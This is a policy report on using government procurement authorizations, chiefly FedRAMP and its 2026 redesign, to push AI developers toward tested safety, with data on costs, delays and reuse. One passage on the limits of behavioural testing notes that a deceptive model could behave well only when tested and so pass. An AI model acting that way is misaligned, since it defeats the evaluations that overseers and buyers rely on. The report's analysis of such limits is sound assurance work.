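# Procurement Authorization as a Lever for AI Assurance

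## What is a procurement authorization, and how could it change what AI companies do?

A procurement authorization is an approval that a product needs before government bodies may use it. The main American example is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, which began in 2011 and reviews the security of cloud services (software and computing power that customers rent over the internet) for US federal agencies. A company without FedRAMP's approval can still sell its service to banks, hospitals and foreign customers, but it can't sell directly to federal agencies. In FedScoop's *Could a FedRAMP rehaul usher in the US government’s AI age?* (2025), Jessica Salmoiraghi of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group that represents OpenAI among others, called the approval "a license to participate."

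Several writers on AI policy want to use government purchasing in a similar way to promote AI safety. Before selling to the government, a developer would have to produce test results and documentation and let an outsider check them. More broadly, they hope these practices would become normal across the industry, including for products that no government buys.

### Four ways a buyer can set conditions

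A contract clause is a promise the vendor makes on signing. In autumn 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's common purchasing, issued a clause for contracts that involve large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The reporter K. Sophie Will (2026) writes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may run its own automated assessments of a model's safety and truthfulness, and that the contractor must report within seven days any material change that weakens the model's guardrails. The clause also overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. These terms give the government considerable power on paper, but the right to test does not oblige anyone to test before the contract starts, and a breach could go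 unnoticed if the buyer never checks.

An attestation is a vendor's own statement that it meets a requirement. A 2022 White House memorandum required agencies to get a signed statement from software producers before using their software. The statement had to confirm that the producer followed specified secure-development practices, according to Wiley's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had advised officials to accept the vendor's word unless the risk justified a check by the buyer or a third party. NIST's reasons included cost and the protection of intellectual property, according to Washington Technology's *NIST Suggests Agencies Accept the Word of Software Producers Per Executive Order* (2022).

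According to *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a vendor's own statement that its product meets requirements is usually enough when failure would do little harm, suitable penalties exist, or someone can pull a bad product off the market. AI meets these conditions only in some cases. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers within minutes, but it cannot recall one whose files the public has already downloaded. In a hospital or a weapons programme, the harm from failure may be large.

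With a third-party certificate, an independent body makes the judgement. The ENERGY STAR label on efficient appliances relies on such certificates. In a presentation on secure software, however, NIST notes that this independence is limited, because the certifier has a financial interest in the assessment, though not in the sale. The vendor often pays for the assessment.

A government authorization adds an official decision. Under FedRAMP, an accredited private firm called a third-party assessor tests the service, and government officials judge the evidence. Other agencies can then rely on the same review. An authorization can therefore include all the other instruments: an assessor's report, signed statements from the vendor, and a contract clause requiring the vendor to keep reporting afterwards.

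All four bind only firms that want the sale, whereas a law can bind every seller. American makers of children's products must have them tested by independent laboratories whoever the customer is, and Carnahan and Phelps list civil and criminal penalties and a recall system among the ways this is enforced. But an AI company can refuse a buyer's terms, and one has done so. In early 2026 the US government ordered all federal agencies to stop using the technology of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after the company's dispute with the Pentagon. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the dispute reportedly began when the Pentagon demanded to be free to use the model for "all lawful purposes". Buyers can therefore also use their purchasing power to push for fewer restrictions on use, as in this dispute.

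### What assurance covers

An authorization is supposed to provide assurance, which is evidence, checked by someone other than the developer, that a system has the properties claimed for it. NIST's glossary entry on *security assurance* similarly describes "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds. The NIST presentation splits the work into four questions: how the product should perform, how we know that it does, who vouches for the result, and whether the result will still hold next week.

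Suppose a health agency wants an AI assistant to answer nurses' questions about medicines. It could set a maximum error rate on a bank of questions, have an outside laboratory run the test and sign a report, and repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model. Retesting is easy to neglect, but it matters more for AI than for most goods. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes.

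A product can also pass every test and still be dangerous if the tests cover the wrong part. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot whose safety standard covers the cord but not the heating element.

A FedRAMP review covers only part of the assurance an AI product needs. Brian Conrad, a former acting director of the programme, told FedScoop that the review looks at whether protections for federal data are in place and does not examine whether the software works as intended. NIST's definition of *System Assurance* includes both freedom from exploitable weaknesses and functioning as intended. A chatbot can run on well-defended servers and still invent a dosage or help a user plan a cyberattack.

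A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore include information security in the scope of an audit, along with deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and social harms such as addiction to AI. An AI authorization that reused FedRAMP's existing checks unchanged would cover mainly information security.

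### The argument in four steps

The case for using purchases to change the whole industry depends on a chain of premises:

1. The government can state a requirement that makes AI products safer, and can test whether a product meets it.
2. The contracts are worth the cost of meeting it.
3. Vendors apply it to their whole product line, including what they sell to everyone else.
4. Rivals and private buyers copy it.

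Chains of premises like this are weaker than they look. If each premise had a 70 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be about 24 per cent. The 70 per cent figure is only illustrative, and in practice each premise will hold to some degree rather than entirely or not at all. If only the first two premises held, the government would still benefit from using better-tested products itself.

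A useful, testable requirement needs a test that an outside laboratory can repeat and whose results predict how the product behaves in real use. Such tests are within reach for some properties. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing (giving a model inputs and judging its outputs), accepts that the method is often adequate for demographic bias, specified kinds of robustness and narrow limits on capability. It is much less hopeful about deception and hidden objectives, which some governance rules now presume that someone can verify. A model that behaved well only when tested would pass. Even without deception, a model's behaviour may vary with its inputs and operating conditions, which makes exhaustive testing infeasible, as *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) points out.

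Royall (2025), in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*, observes that accredited laboratories test many other goods before governments buy them, and that AI has no such system. Government buyers are often unprepared as well. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) reports that when public tenders specify the interaction between people and an AI system at all, they leave decisions about how the system should act to suppliers. The premise therefore looks reasonable for narrow requirements but doubtful for those that would address the most serious worries.

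The useful figures for judging whether government contracts are worth the cost of compliance are that cost, what a vendor earns from government sales, and how many vendors apply for authorization, decline to apply, or give up. Advocates tend to cite total budgets instead. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) cites the US military's $916 billion a year, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) cites California's $310.8 billion. Most of that money has nothing to do with AI, and a vendor will consider only the part it might win.

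FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said in March 2025 that the process was so expensive and burdensome that most companies never considered it. FedScoop put the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars, and in some cases millions. A leading AI developer can afford that, but a start-up may not bother. Smaller public buyers have a different problem, a lack of leverage with AI vendors, and *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) cites earlier research on this problem in governments. Approval is also less valuable to vendors when their tools can reach government users without it. City employees buy cheap AI tools on government purchasing cards or use free ones, and suppliers add AI features to existing contracts, as Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* describes.

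One could test whether vendors keep a single product line by comparing the government and commercial versions of the same product before and after a procurement rule. Vendors have a reason to keep the versions alike, since two cost more to maintain than one. Training a leading model is so expensive that both versions will usually share it, but a developer can cheaply vary the filters, instructions and access limits around the model from customer to customer.

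Spillover is a change in products or firms that a purchasing rule does not bind. The available evidence from cloud products is not encouraging. OpenAI offers agencies a separate ChatGPT Gov, and Peter Guerra of Oracle told FedScoop that his company's new AI services reach commercial customers first while the government waits for FedRAMP. A company can meet a hosting requirement by changing only the government version, but a requirement to test the underlying model would be harder to confine to that version, because the findings would apply, at least in part, to every product built on the model. The amount of spillover therefore probably depends on which layer of the product the rule covers.

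**Copying by others.** This is the hardest premise to establish, because companies adopt safety practices for many reasons, including customers' demands, insurers and other countries' laws. Good evidence would be private contracts that name the government's approval, or firms with no public customers that adopted the practice only after the rule. The mechanism is plausible. Brundage and colleagues argue that businesses without much AI expertise could rely on a shared audit instead of doing their own investigation, and that without one, a careless vendor can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less.

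The GovAI Coalition offers a partial example from local government. Its members share AI standards and contract terms and keep a registry of compliant vendors. Tech Policy Press' *The Power of the Collective Purse* predicts that being listed will give vendors a competitive advantage. This is a forecast about public buyers, so it doesn't show what a bank or a hospital chain would do.

### Who makes the case, and who objects

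Brundage and colleagues give the most carefully bounded version. They describe procurement as a potential "middle-ground" between industry-wide mandates and government inaction. A government could require an audit before it buys AI services for high-stakes fields such as health and defence, and it would specify the level of assurance, the risks to cover and the accreditation an auditor needs. The authors expect this to enlarge the market for auditors and speed up safety improvements. They also think it will not be enough, however strong the policy, since some frontier developers do not sell to governments and nobody knows how far insurers, investors and business customers would make up the missing demand. (Several of the authors work for organizations that test or audit AI, so a rule like this would bring some of them work. The concession is more persuasive for that.)

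Moreira Tomei and colleagues make a bolder case, treating procurement as one of four market forces that can govern AI, alongside insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence. They suggest that vendors who met set risk benchmarks could enter lucrative markets more easily. They cite the Apollo programme, crediting its strict requirements with advances in electronics, software and materials that later reached civilian products. Apollo is a weak precedent because NASA was paying for new technology, and technology that spreads because it is useful tells us little about whether a testing duty would spread. The paper also explains NASA's rules through the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which took effect in 1984, more than a decade after the last Moon landing.

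Others value the lever for different reasons. *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024), written for the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, focuses on the government's own responsible use of AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the British government planned to build an assurance tool into its purchasing rules expressly to drive adoption in the private sector. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), on AI assessment in the Global South, presents each major purchase as a source of demand for local evaluators and argues that procurement survives political cycles better than AI statutes do.

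The American attestation rule is an awkward case for that last claim. It lasted from 2022 until January 2026, when Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, ended it with a short memorandum, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). Terms in a signed contract may well outlast an election, but a purchasing policy that one official can withdraw is easier to undo than a statute.

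The case against authorization is that approvals are expensive, protect the firms that already hold them, and turn safety into paperwork. Moreira Tomei and colleagues concede that compliance costs create barriers to entry. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites a survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products. The survey found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms opted out because of the price. The roadmap also warns that certifying AI assurance methods now could imply a consensus that does not exist. Vought complained that the attestation rule "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He gave no figures for the burden or the security gained, and the rule relied on vendors' own statements, so his memorandum is poor evidence against outside testing. The memorandum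 still let agencies use the attestation form.

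## How does FedRAMP approve a cloud service?

In 2010 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) began requiring federal agencies to move their computing to the cloud where they could. Each agency is responsible for the security of the systems it uses, so several might review the same cloud service and ask its vendor the same questions. OMB created FedRAMP in 2011 to end this repetition. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the programme, described the idea as "do once, use many times", according to *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of federal programmes.

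OMB's memorandum of December 2011 required agencies to use only FedRAMP-approved cloud services, except for private clouds that serve one organization and sit entirely inside federal facilities. Services already in use had two years from June 2012 to comply. Enforcement has been less strict than the rule. At the end of 2022, nine of 23 major agencies told OMB that they were using unapproved services, and GAO attributed this partly to OMB's failure to monitor compliance. Vendors deciding whether to seek approval will notice that some agencies buy without it.

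### The original procedure

Most approved services have come through a procedure officials now call Rev5, after the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue of security controls. Vendors can apply this way until June 11, 2027.

The vendor first rates how much harm a failure would do. A federal standard covers three kinds of failure: someone reads data they shouldn't, someone alters it, or nobody can reach it. The service's impact level is Low if the harm to the agency or to individuals would be limited, Moderate if it would be serious, and High if it would be severe or catastrophic. Police, emergency, financial and health systems are typically High.

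The impact level determines the baseline, the list of NIST controls that the service must meet. A control is a single safeguard, such as fire protection, staff screening or the handling of failed log-ins. FedRAMP's 2023 baselines had 156 controls for Low, 323 for Moderate and 410 for High, according to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls*. Many controls contain blanks, such as the number of failed log-ins that locks an account. FedRAMP used to fill in many of these blanks itself, but its 2026 rules leave most of them to the vendor.

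The vendor next writes a system security plan, which describes the service and explains how it meets each control. FedRAMP's (2023) template for the plan has twelve numbered sections and seventeen appendices, and it calls for a diagram with a prominent border, "e.g., a bold red line", around everything the authorization covers. A vendor may run other features from the same environment but leave them outside the border. Those features have no FedRAMP approval, and a customer that uses them accepts the risk. An AI assistant added to an approved office suite could easily be such a feature.

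The vendor also needs a sponsor, a federal agency that wants the service enough to be the first to review it. GAO found that vendors struggled to find sponsors and that agencies said they lacked the money and staff. Agencies have little incentive to sponsor a service because the sponsor does most of the government's work and later users get the benefit.

Once the vendor has a sponsor, it hires a third-party assessor, which writes a test plan, tests the service and reports its findings. The vendor then lists the remaining weaknesses, with dates for fixing them, in a "plan of action and milestones", so an approved service can have known flaws.

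The sponsoring agency reviews these documents, raises problems, and weighs the remaining risk. If it is satisfied, it issues an authority to operate (ATO), its formal decision to accept the risk of running that system. FedRAMP's office at GSA carries out the central review only after the ATO is issued. It reads the assessor's plan and report, can require further fixes, and then lists the service as authorized on the FedRAMP Marketplace, a public website.

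Vendors used to be able to apply to the Joint Authorization Board instead of finding a sponsor. The board was made up of the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA. It picked services partly by how much agencies already used them. It required a preliminary readiness assessment, which was optional for vendors with a sponsor, and then reviewed the security documents in depth. A successful vendor received a provisional ATO. It was provisional because the board could not accept the risk on behalf of the agencies that would use the service.

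A second agency that wants the service can rely on the existing review, but it still has to issue its own ATO. The review doesn't cover whether the second agency's staff have set up the service properly or how sensitive the data they will put into it is.

After approval, vendors had to scan for vulnerabilities every month, report incidents and undergo periodic reassessment. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that most people involved had come to treat "continuous monitoring" as another name for vulnerability scans, and that vendors mostly used plans of action to leave weaknesses unfixed for long periods. FedRAMP was promoting a replacement when it wrote this, but it is still an unusual admission for an agency to make about its own procedure.

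### What Congress and the White House changed

FedRAMP operated under an OMB memorandum for eleven years, until the FedRAMP Authorization Act of December 2022 established it in statute. The Act replaced the Joint Authorization Board with a FedRAMP Board, appointed by OMB, that sets requirements and helps speed up approvals. It also created an advisory committee with members from government and industry.

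The Act's most important provision for reuse is the presumption of adequacy. An agency must start by assuming that the security assessment behind a FedRAMP authorization is good enough to support its own ATO. It can still decide that the service is too risky for its purposes, but it should not repeat the whole review out of habit or distrust.

In July 2024, OMB replaced the 2011 policy with memorandum M-24-15. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* reproduces the memorandum's four goals for FedRAMP. It was to lead an expert security programme, enlarge the Marketplace quickly by offering new routes to approval, automate the handling of assessments, and avoid pushing companies to "create separate, dedicated offerings for Federal use".

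That last goal bears directly on spillover, because a vendor with a government-only edition can confine a safeguard to it.

### FedRAMP 20x

GSA announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x in March 2025. It piloted the redesign first on Low-impact services and then, from November 2025 to March 2026, on Moderate ones. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced the end of the pilot stage in June 2026, with the publication of the Consolidated Rules for 2026. These rules also cover services that hold a Rev5 authorization, and they become mandatory for everyone on January 1, 2027.

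Under the old procedure, vendors explained how they met each of several hundred controls. Under 20x, they show that they achieve a shorter list of outcomes, the Key Security Indicators. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) reads, in full, "Logs are persistently reviewed and audited." Another is that the provider logs and monitors changes to the service. Each indicator comes with a list of related NIST controls, but the vendor decides how to demonstrate the outcome.

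The evidence goes into a Security Decision Record, which replaces the security plan. Vendors supply it in a form that people can read and also as JSON, a text format that software can process. According to FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026), the vendor must explain for each indicator:

- what it measures and why,
- how often any repeated measurement runs,
- why the measurement is good evidence for the indicator, and
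- how it knows that the measurement is accurate and the safeguard is working.

An assessor independently checks the record. The vendor may also report that it has no measure for an indicator, if it explains why and states the resulting risk to customers. Part of 20x is therefore a duty to comply or explain. A service could get approval with a gap its vendor has disclosed, and the buyer would be responsible for reading the explanation.

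The evidence must also be recent. For a Class B application (the classes are explained below), FedRAMP (2026) requires a package that the vendor has checked within the previous seven days and an independent assessment less than three months old. An assessor can update an assessment that is three to nine months old by reviewing what has changed.

Some of this also applies to Rev5, the older route. Vendors using it must replace their Word and Excel templates with structured data, and a list of "accepted weaknesses" replaces the plan of action and milestones. FedRAMP says existing Rev5 authorizations will stay active until at least the end of 2028.

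#### The four classes

The 2026 rules also call the approval a "certification", although the statute still uses "authorization". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), FedRAMP changed the term to avoid confusion with an agency's authority to operate. Classes A to D replace the old impact levels.

| Class | Nearest old level | Use for which FedRAMP presumes it adequate | Sponsor needed under 20x? | Sponsor needed under Rev5? |
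|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Pilots, testing and very low-risk uses | No | Class not offered |
| B | Low | Most Low-impact systems | No | Generally yes |
| C | Moderate | Most Low- and Moderate-impact systems | No | Generally yes |
| D | High | Most systems at any impact level | Route due in 2027 | Yes |

Since August 31, 2026, vendors have been able to apply for Classes B and C without an agency sponsor. Only Class D still requires one in every case, according to FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Path*. FedScoop reported that a 20x pilot for Class D would start between October 2026 and March 2027. Rev5 also has a temporary exception to the sponsor requirement for Classes B and C. It covers vendors that lost a sponsor between January 2025 and March 2026, when the government was cutting contracts, and some that completed a readiness assessment in that period.

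FedRAMP says a service's class shows how much assurance information the vendor has promised to supply, not how secure the service is. A very secure service may hold only Class A or B because its owner doesn't want to pay for more reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises vendors, wrongly writes that the classes represent the level of security a service will provide, and a busy purchasing officer could make the same mistake.

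FedRAMP's explanation of the classes also contains some evidence on spillover. Vendors in Classes C and D typically give agencies "information and timeframes that they would never share with private-sector customers". So the disclosure the government gets at these levels has mostly not become normal elsewhere. Security may have improved for everyone, but a private buyer would have trouble finding out whether it has.

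In Class A, the government accepts a form of assurance that private buyers had already made common. FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* recommends Class A to most newcomers and says it is designed for commercial products that already have a SOC 2 Type II report. This is an outside auditor's report on how well a company's controls worked over a period of months, and business customers often ask for one. However, FedRAMP calls Class A transitory and gives the SOC 2 report no credit towards the higher classes.

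### One requirement under both procedures

A payroll service might send employees' records from its web servers to a database. Anyone who can tap the connection could read or change the records unless the vendor encrypts them on the way.

NIST's control SC-8 requires a system to protect the confidentiality or integrity of transmitted information, or both, and an enhancement to it calls for cryptography. Under the original procedure, the vendor described its method in the appendix on controls and drew each connection on a data-flow diagram, labelled with the type of encryption. A separate table listed each connection's source, destination and cryptographic module, which is the software or hardware that does the encrypting. Federal policy required modules that had passed testing under a NIST-run programme, although Low-impact services needed them only for checking multi-factor log-ins. If the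 vendor found a connection without encryption, it added an entry to its plan of action. The assessor then checked the encryption during the security assessment.

The wording of SC-8 leaves it unclear whether "transmitted" covers traffic between two machines inside the vendor's own boundary. *Encryption of Data In Transit*, published in February 2020 by InfusionPoints, a firm that advises vendors, reports that FedRAMP's central office had changed its position. The office had previously been concerned with traffic that crossed the boundary and some key flows inside it, but now wanted encryption on all traffic that could support it. It would not accept a promise to add missing encryption later, and it held up Marketplace listings even when the sponsoring agency had signed off. Vendors had reason to resent a rule that became stricter without a change in its text, but the episode shows that the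 central review could overrule an agency's more relaxed view.

The matching indicator under 20x has become broader. A pilot version read "Encrypt or otherwise secure network traffic" (FedRAMP, *Service Configuration*). The final version reads "Information is encrypted or otherwise secured from unwanted access or modification" (FedRAMP, *Service Configuration*, 2026). The final version also covers stored data, and FedRAMP links it to 19 NIST controls and enhancements, including SC-8.

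The payroll company could meet it by writing a program that tries every hour to open an unencrypted connection to each of its servers and counts how many accept. This example is invented, since FedRAMP prescribes no particular check. In its Security Decision Record, the company would explain the check, argue that it is good evidence, and confirm that the program works. The assessor would add a judgement on those points. For Class B, the company would summarize the results for the past 30 days and for up to a year. For Class C, it would also hand over every daily figure.

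The company would still have to list its cryptographic modules. FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) now says that a vendor may, should or must use NIST-validated modules, depending on the class. FedRAMP has also stopped assuming that all federal customer data is sensitive. The vendor documents where it uses validated encryption, and the agency decides whether that suits its plans.

The old FedRAMP file mapped every known connection but described the service on a particular date, so it would not show a buyer that a careless engineer had switched off encryption the following week. The 20x record would show this, provided the check covers the server in question. Neither would reveal a connection the vendor had forgotten unless the assessor looked for it.

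The assessor's diligence therefore matters a lot under 20x. In a review of the pilot's Moderate stage, FedRAMP (2026) reported that assessors valued the collaboration but were unsure how deeply and widely to test. It also found that approvals went faster when assessors had examined the code behind the automated checks and when vendors had clearly defined what counted as a failure. Both practices would help in testing AI systems, where a developer could otherwise choose a measure that makes its system look good and report it accurately every day.

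### Who decides whether a service is safe enough?

In its 2024 memorandum, OMB described FedRAMP as an expert body that would test vendors' claims. The memorandum's first goal was a programme "grounded in technical expertise and risk management" that would focus agencies and vendors on the security features that matter most against the most serious threats. In 2026 GSA described a more modest role, in which FedRAMP supplies information about a service and each agency judges the risk of using it. FedRAMP says far too many people, inside and outside government, had taken its approval for a blanket acceptance of risk across the government.

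GSA is right about the law on that point. Congress defined a FedRAMP authorization as a certification that a product "has completed a FedRAMP authorization process", and agencies have always had the duty to accept or refuse risk. Leaving that decision to agencies also makes practical sense, because a central office can't know how an agency plans to use a product. The same file-sharing service might be harmless for publishing park maps and dangerous for storing witnesses' addresses.

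But agencies may be badly placed to check whether a vendor's claims are true, which is a different task from judging whether a use is acceptable. GAO sent questions to only six agencies, but some of them said they lacked the resources even to sponsor a service. The presumption of adequacy also discourages agencies from redoing the assessment. That makes sense only if someone in government has already examined the assessment properly. Under the old procedure, the sponsor did this before FedRAMP's own review, but Classes A to C of 20x have no sponsor. If FedRAMP only confirmed that a package was complete, the only outsider to have tested the claims would be an assessor hired by the vendor.

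FedRAMP does more than its description of itself suggests. Under 20x, it conducts its own initial assessment and approves vendors directly. It also presumes that Class C is "adequate" for most Moderate-impact systems, which is a judgment about safety despite what the text accompanying its table says about information. The reliability of that judgment depends on how rigorously FedRAMP's reviewers question the vendor before granting approval.

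An office that authorized AI systems would have to settle the same question first. Leaving the judgement to agencies would be harder for AI than for cloud services, because an official who can follow a report on encryption may not know how to interpret a test for deception.

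## What has FedRAMP cost, how long has it taken, and how often are its approvals reused?

After fifteen years of FedRAMP, nobody has reliable figures on what an authorization costs. MeriTalk (2016), a government technology news outlet, complained that no one could say what approval by the Joint Authorization Board cost a vendor. FedRAMP replied that it was working with several vendors to find out. The best official figures are still the estimates that eight vendors gave GAO for its January 2024 report.

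### What vendors and agencies said they spent

GAO sent a questionnaire to six agencies and 13 vendors, three of them small businesses. It chose the two agencies that had issued the most authorizations, two from the middle of the range, and two at random from the 11 that had issued few. It picked eight of the vendors at random from those whose services had received or renewed an authorization between 2020 and 2022. The other five ran the services that agencies used most.

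GAO warns that the sample is too small and selective to support conclusions about agencies or vendors in general. It also includes only vendors that succeeded, so the study can't show how many companies gave up partway or never applied because of the cost.

Eight vendors estimated their costs at $300,000 to $3.7 million each, or about $12.4 million in total. Three others had no figures, and two did not answer the questionnaire.

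Much of that twelvefold range may come from differences in what vendors counted. All eight included their third-party assessor's fee, but four left out the cost of their own staff and contractors. Three, including two small businesses, counted the cost of rebuilding their infrastructure to meet the requirements. One vendor's figure of about $367,000 covered only the assessor's fee, while a small business's figure of $3 million also included its labour and the rebuilding. The two might have spent similar amounts. GAO did not check any of the figures.

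The agencies' estimates, which cover the government's side of the work, have the same problem.

| Agency | Services with an estimate | Estimated cost per service | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 27 of 27 | About $380,000 | One average applied to all |
| Health and Human Services | 18 of 37 | About $69,000 for 16 services, $16,000 for two | Averages based on staff time |
| Homeland Security | 7 of 7 | $12,000 to $378,000 | Separate estimate for each |
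| Treasury | 5 of 9 | $205,000 to $706,000 | Project and budget records |
| Small Business Administration | 2 of 2 | About $18,000 | One average applied to both |
| Labor | None | None | Did not track costs |

GAO reports that nearly all of these figures fell between $69,000 and $400,000. But Veterans Affairs and Health and Human Services each supplied only an average, and those two averages cover 43 of the 59 services. The range therefore mostly reflects how two departments calculated their costs. Veterans Affairs may review vendors five times as thoroughly as Health and Human Services does, or it may just count more of its staff's time. Homeland Security and the Treasury also included the cost of approving their own systems that ran on the cloud service, and Homeland Security added the cost of the yearly checks that follow approval.

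Coalfire's *FedRAMP Opens the Door to Charging CSPs* cites an unnamed independent study that put a vendor's average initial cost at $2 million. Coalfire is an assessment firm and was arguing that the government should pay more of the programme's costs. Still, the figure is close to the $1.55 million average among GAO's eight vendors, half of which left out labour. One to a few million dollars seems a fair guess for a typical vendor's cost under the old procedure.

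GAO recommended that OMB tell agencies to track what they spend on sponsoring authorizations. OMB's July 2024 memorandum requires agencies to report those costs, so GAO has closed the recommendation as implemented. GAO cited no new cost data in its explanation.

The benefits are even harder to measure. In a survey for GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), almost half of 24 agencies said FedRAMP had improved the security of their data. A count of breaches or of flaws fixed would be much better evidence than the agencies' own opinions.

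### Where the time and money went

The 2024 report lists six obstacles, each of which at least three agencies or vendors had mentioned:

- Both sides waited for replies. One vendor heard nothing from the Joint Authorization Board for several months after submitting its documents.
- Four agencies said vendors arrived unprepared. Some didn't understand the process, and some lacked full support inside their own companies.
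- Five agencies lacked the money, staff or time to sponsor a service.
- Eight vendors found it slow and expensive to adapt services they had built for commercial customers. Four said they had to duplicate functions such as vulnerability management, once for commercial customers and once for the government.
- Four vendors struggled to find a sponsor.
- Three vendors had trouble with assessors. Two complained that assessors interpreted the requirements inconsistently, and one of the two said this could raise its costs significantly.

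Only the work of adapting the service changes the product. The rest is waiting, paperwork, persuasion and argument about what the rules mean. Better security tests would not have removed most of that, and an AI approval scheme with too few reviewers would face the same delays however good its tests were.

### How often agencies reuse an approval

The expense makes more sense if many agencies rely on the same review. The 24 major agencies held 390 authorizations to use FedRAMP-approved services in June 2017, 926 in July 2019, and 1,478 in April 2023. Growth slowed from about 257 authorizations a year in the first period to about 147 a year in the second.

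In April 2023, FedRAMP had 300 authorized services, with an average of about 4.9 agency authorizations each. That average includes sponsors' original approvals, so agencies had reused each service's approval about four times on average.

This is probably an undercount. Smaller agencies are missing from it, and some large ones did not always tell FedRAMP what they had approved. GAO's 2019 report recommended that several agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Institutes of Health, send FedRAMP their authorization letters. Reuse may also be uneven across products, which the average does not show. An email system could have dozens of users while a specialist product has only its sponsor.

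Reuse seems to have picked up since then. FedRAMP (2025) counted 350 new reuse authorizations in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). That is more than twice the yearly growth between 2019 and 2023, though the 2025 figure is a count of new letters and the earlier one is the net change in a total. It is still only about one new agency that year for each service on the Marketplace at the start of the year.

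On July 17, 2026, FedRAMP removed its reuse figures from the public Marketplace, although it still tracks them internally. Outsiders will now find it harder to follow reuse. A product's page still shows how many agencies have authorized it, but that count combines the original approval with later ones. Removing the figures is a strange choice, since FedRAMP exists so that agencies can share reviews.

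#### Agencies that go around the rule

In 2019, 15 of the 24 agencies told GAO that they did not always use FedRAMP. One of them was using 90 unauthorized cloud services, and the other 14 were using a total of 157. Of 47 vendors, 31 also said agencies had used services of theirs that lacked authorization.

At the end of 2022, nine agencies admitted to OMB that they were using unauthorized services, including the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP. The true number is probably higher, because Veterans Affairs and the Treasury were not among the nine but told GAO's auditors that they had used such services. Their reasons included special needs that no approved service met, and services that predated FedRAMP. GAO judged the data too unreliable to determine the total number of unauthorized services in use, so the drop from 15 agencies to nine is weak evidence that compliance improved.

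### Why agencies look again

The presumption of adequacy became law in December 2022, so nearly all the authorizations in GAO's last count predate it. But the presumption alone was never likely to end repeat reviews. In December 2023 the Business Software Alliance complained that FedRAMP had failed to reduce duplicated effort, and in June 2025 FedRAMP was still planning a playbook to help agencies reuse authorizations (FedRAMP, 2025).

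Agencies have also had good reasons to distrust the files. For its 2019 report, GAO examined the paperwork behind selected services at four agencies. It found security plans that did not fully describe the safeguards and assessment reports that did not summarize whether they had worked. A second agency that received such a file would have to ask more questions or simply trust the first agency's decision. Assessors are also inconsistent, so two reports with the same conclusion may rest on very different amounts of testing.

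The official who signs an ATO also risks blame. If the service leaks data, "another department approved it" is a poor defence, while an extra month of review does the official little harm by comparison. The presumption gives officials a starting point, but it doesn't protect them if something goes wrong.

Other agencies rely almost entirely on shared reviews. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade association, said in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used and left both approval and later monitoring to other departments. GAO's figures can't show which practice is more common because GAO counts each reuse as one authorization, whether an official spent an afternoon or six months on it.

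### What approval would cost a small AI firm per customer

If approval costs a vendor $1.55 million, the average for GAO's eight vendors, and *n* agencies use the service, the cost per agency is $1.55 million divided by *n*. With the average of 4.9 agencies, that is about $315,000. The table also shows the result for the lowest and highest costs vendors reported.

| Agencies using the service | If approval costs $300,000 | If it costs $1.55 million | If it costs $3.7 million |
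|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000 | $1.55 million | $3.7 million |
| 5 | $60,000 | $310,000 | $740,000 |
| 20 | $15,000 | $77,500 | $185,000 |

A vendor's cost per agency depends on how many agencies it reaches as well as how much it spends. A vendor that spends $3.7 million and reaches 20 agencies pays $185,000 per agency, which is less than one that spends $300,000 and reaches only its sponsor.

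The calculation assumes that approval is a one-off cost, that each authorization means a paying customer, and that all customers spend the same. It leaves out what agencies spend on their own reviews. It also leaves out yearly assessments and continuous monitoring, so the true cost is higher. The cost could be much higher for an AI product that needs retesting whenever the model changes.

Suppose a start-up keeps 20 cents of every dollar of government sales before paying for approval. To break even, it would need $7.75 million in sales from one agency, $1.55 million each from five, or $387,500 each from 20. A company that already sells office software across the government can expect to reach 20 agencies, but a start-up has to pay most of the cost of approval before it knows whether it will get a second customer.

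It may also wait a long time. If its service gained one new agency a year, roughly the average in fiscal 2025, it would take four years to go from one agency to five, and few AI products last that long without being replaced.

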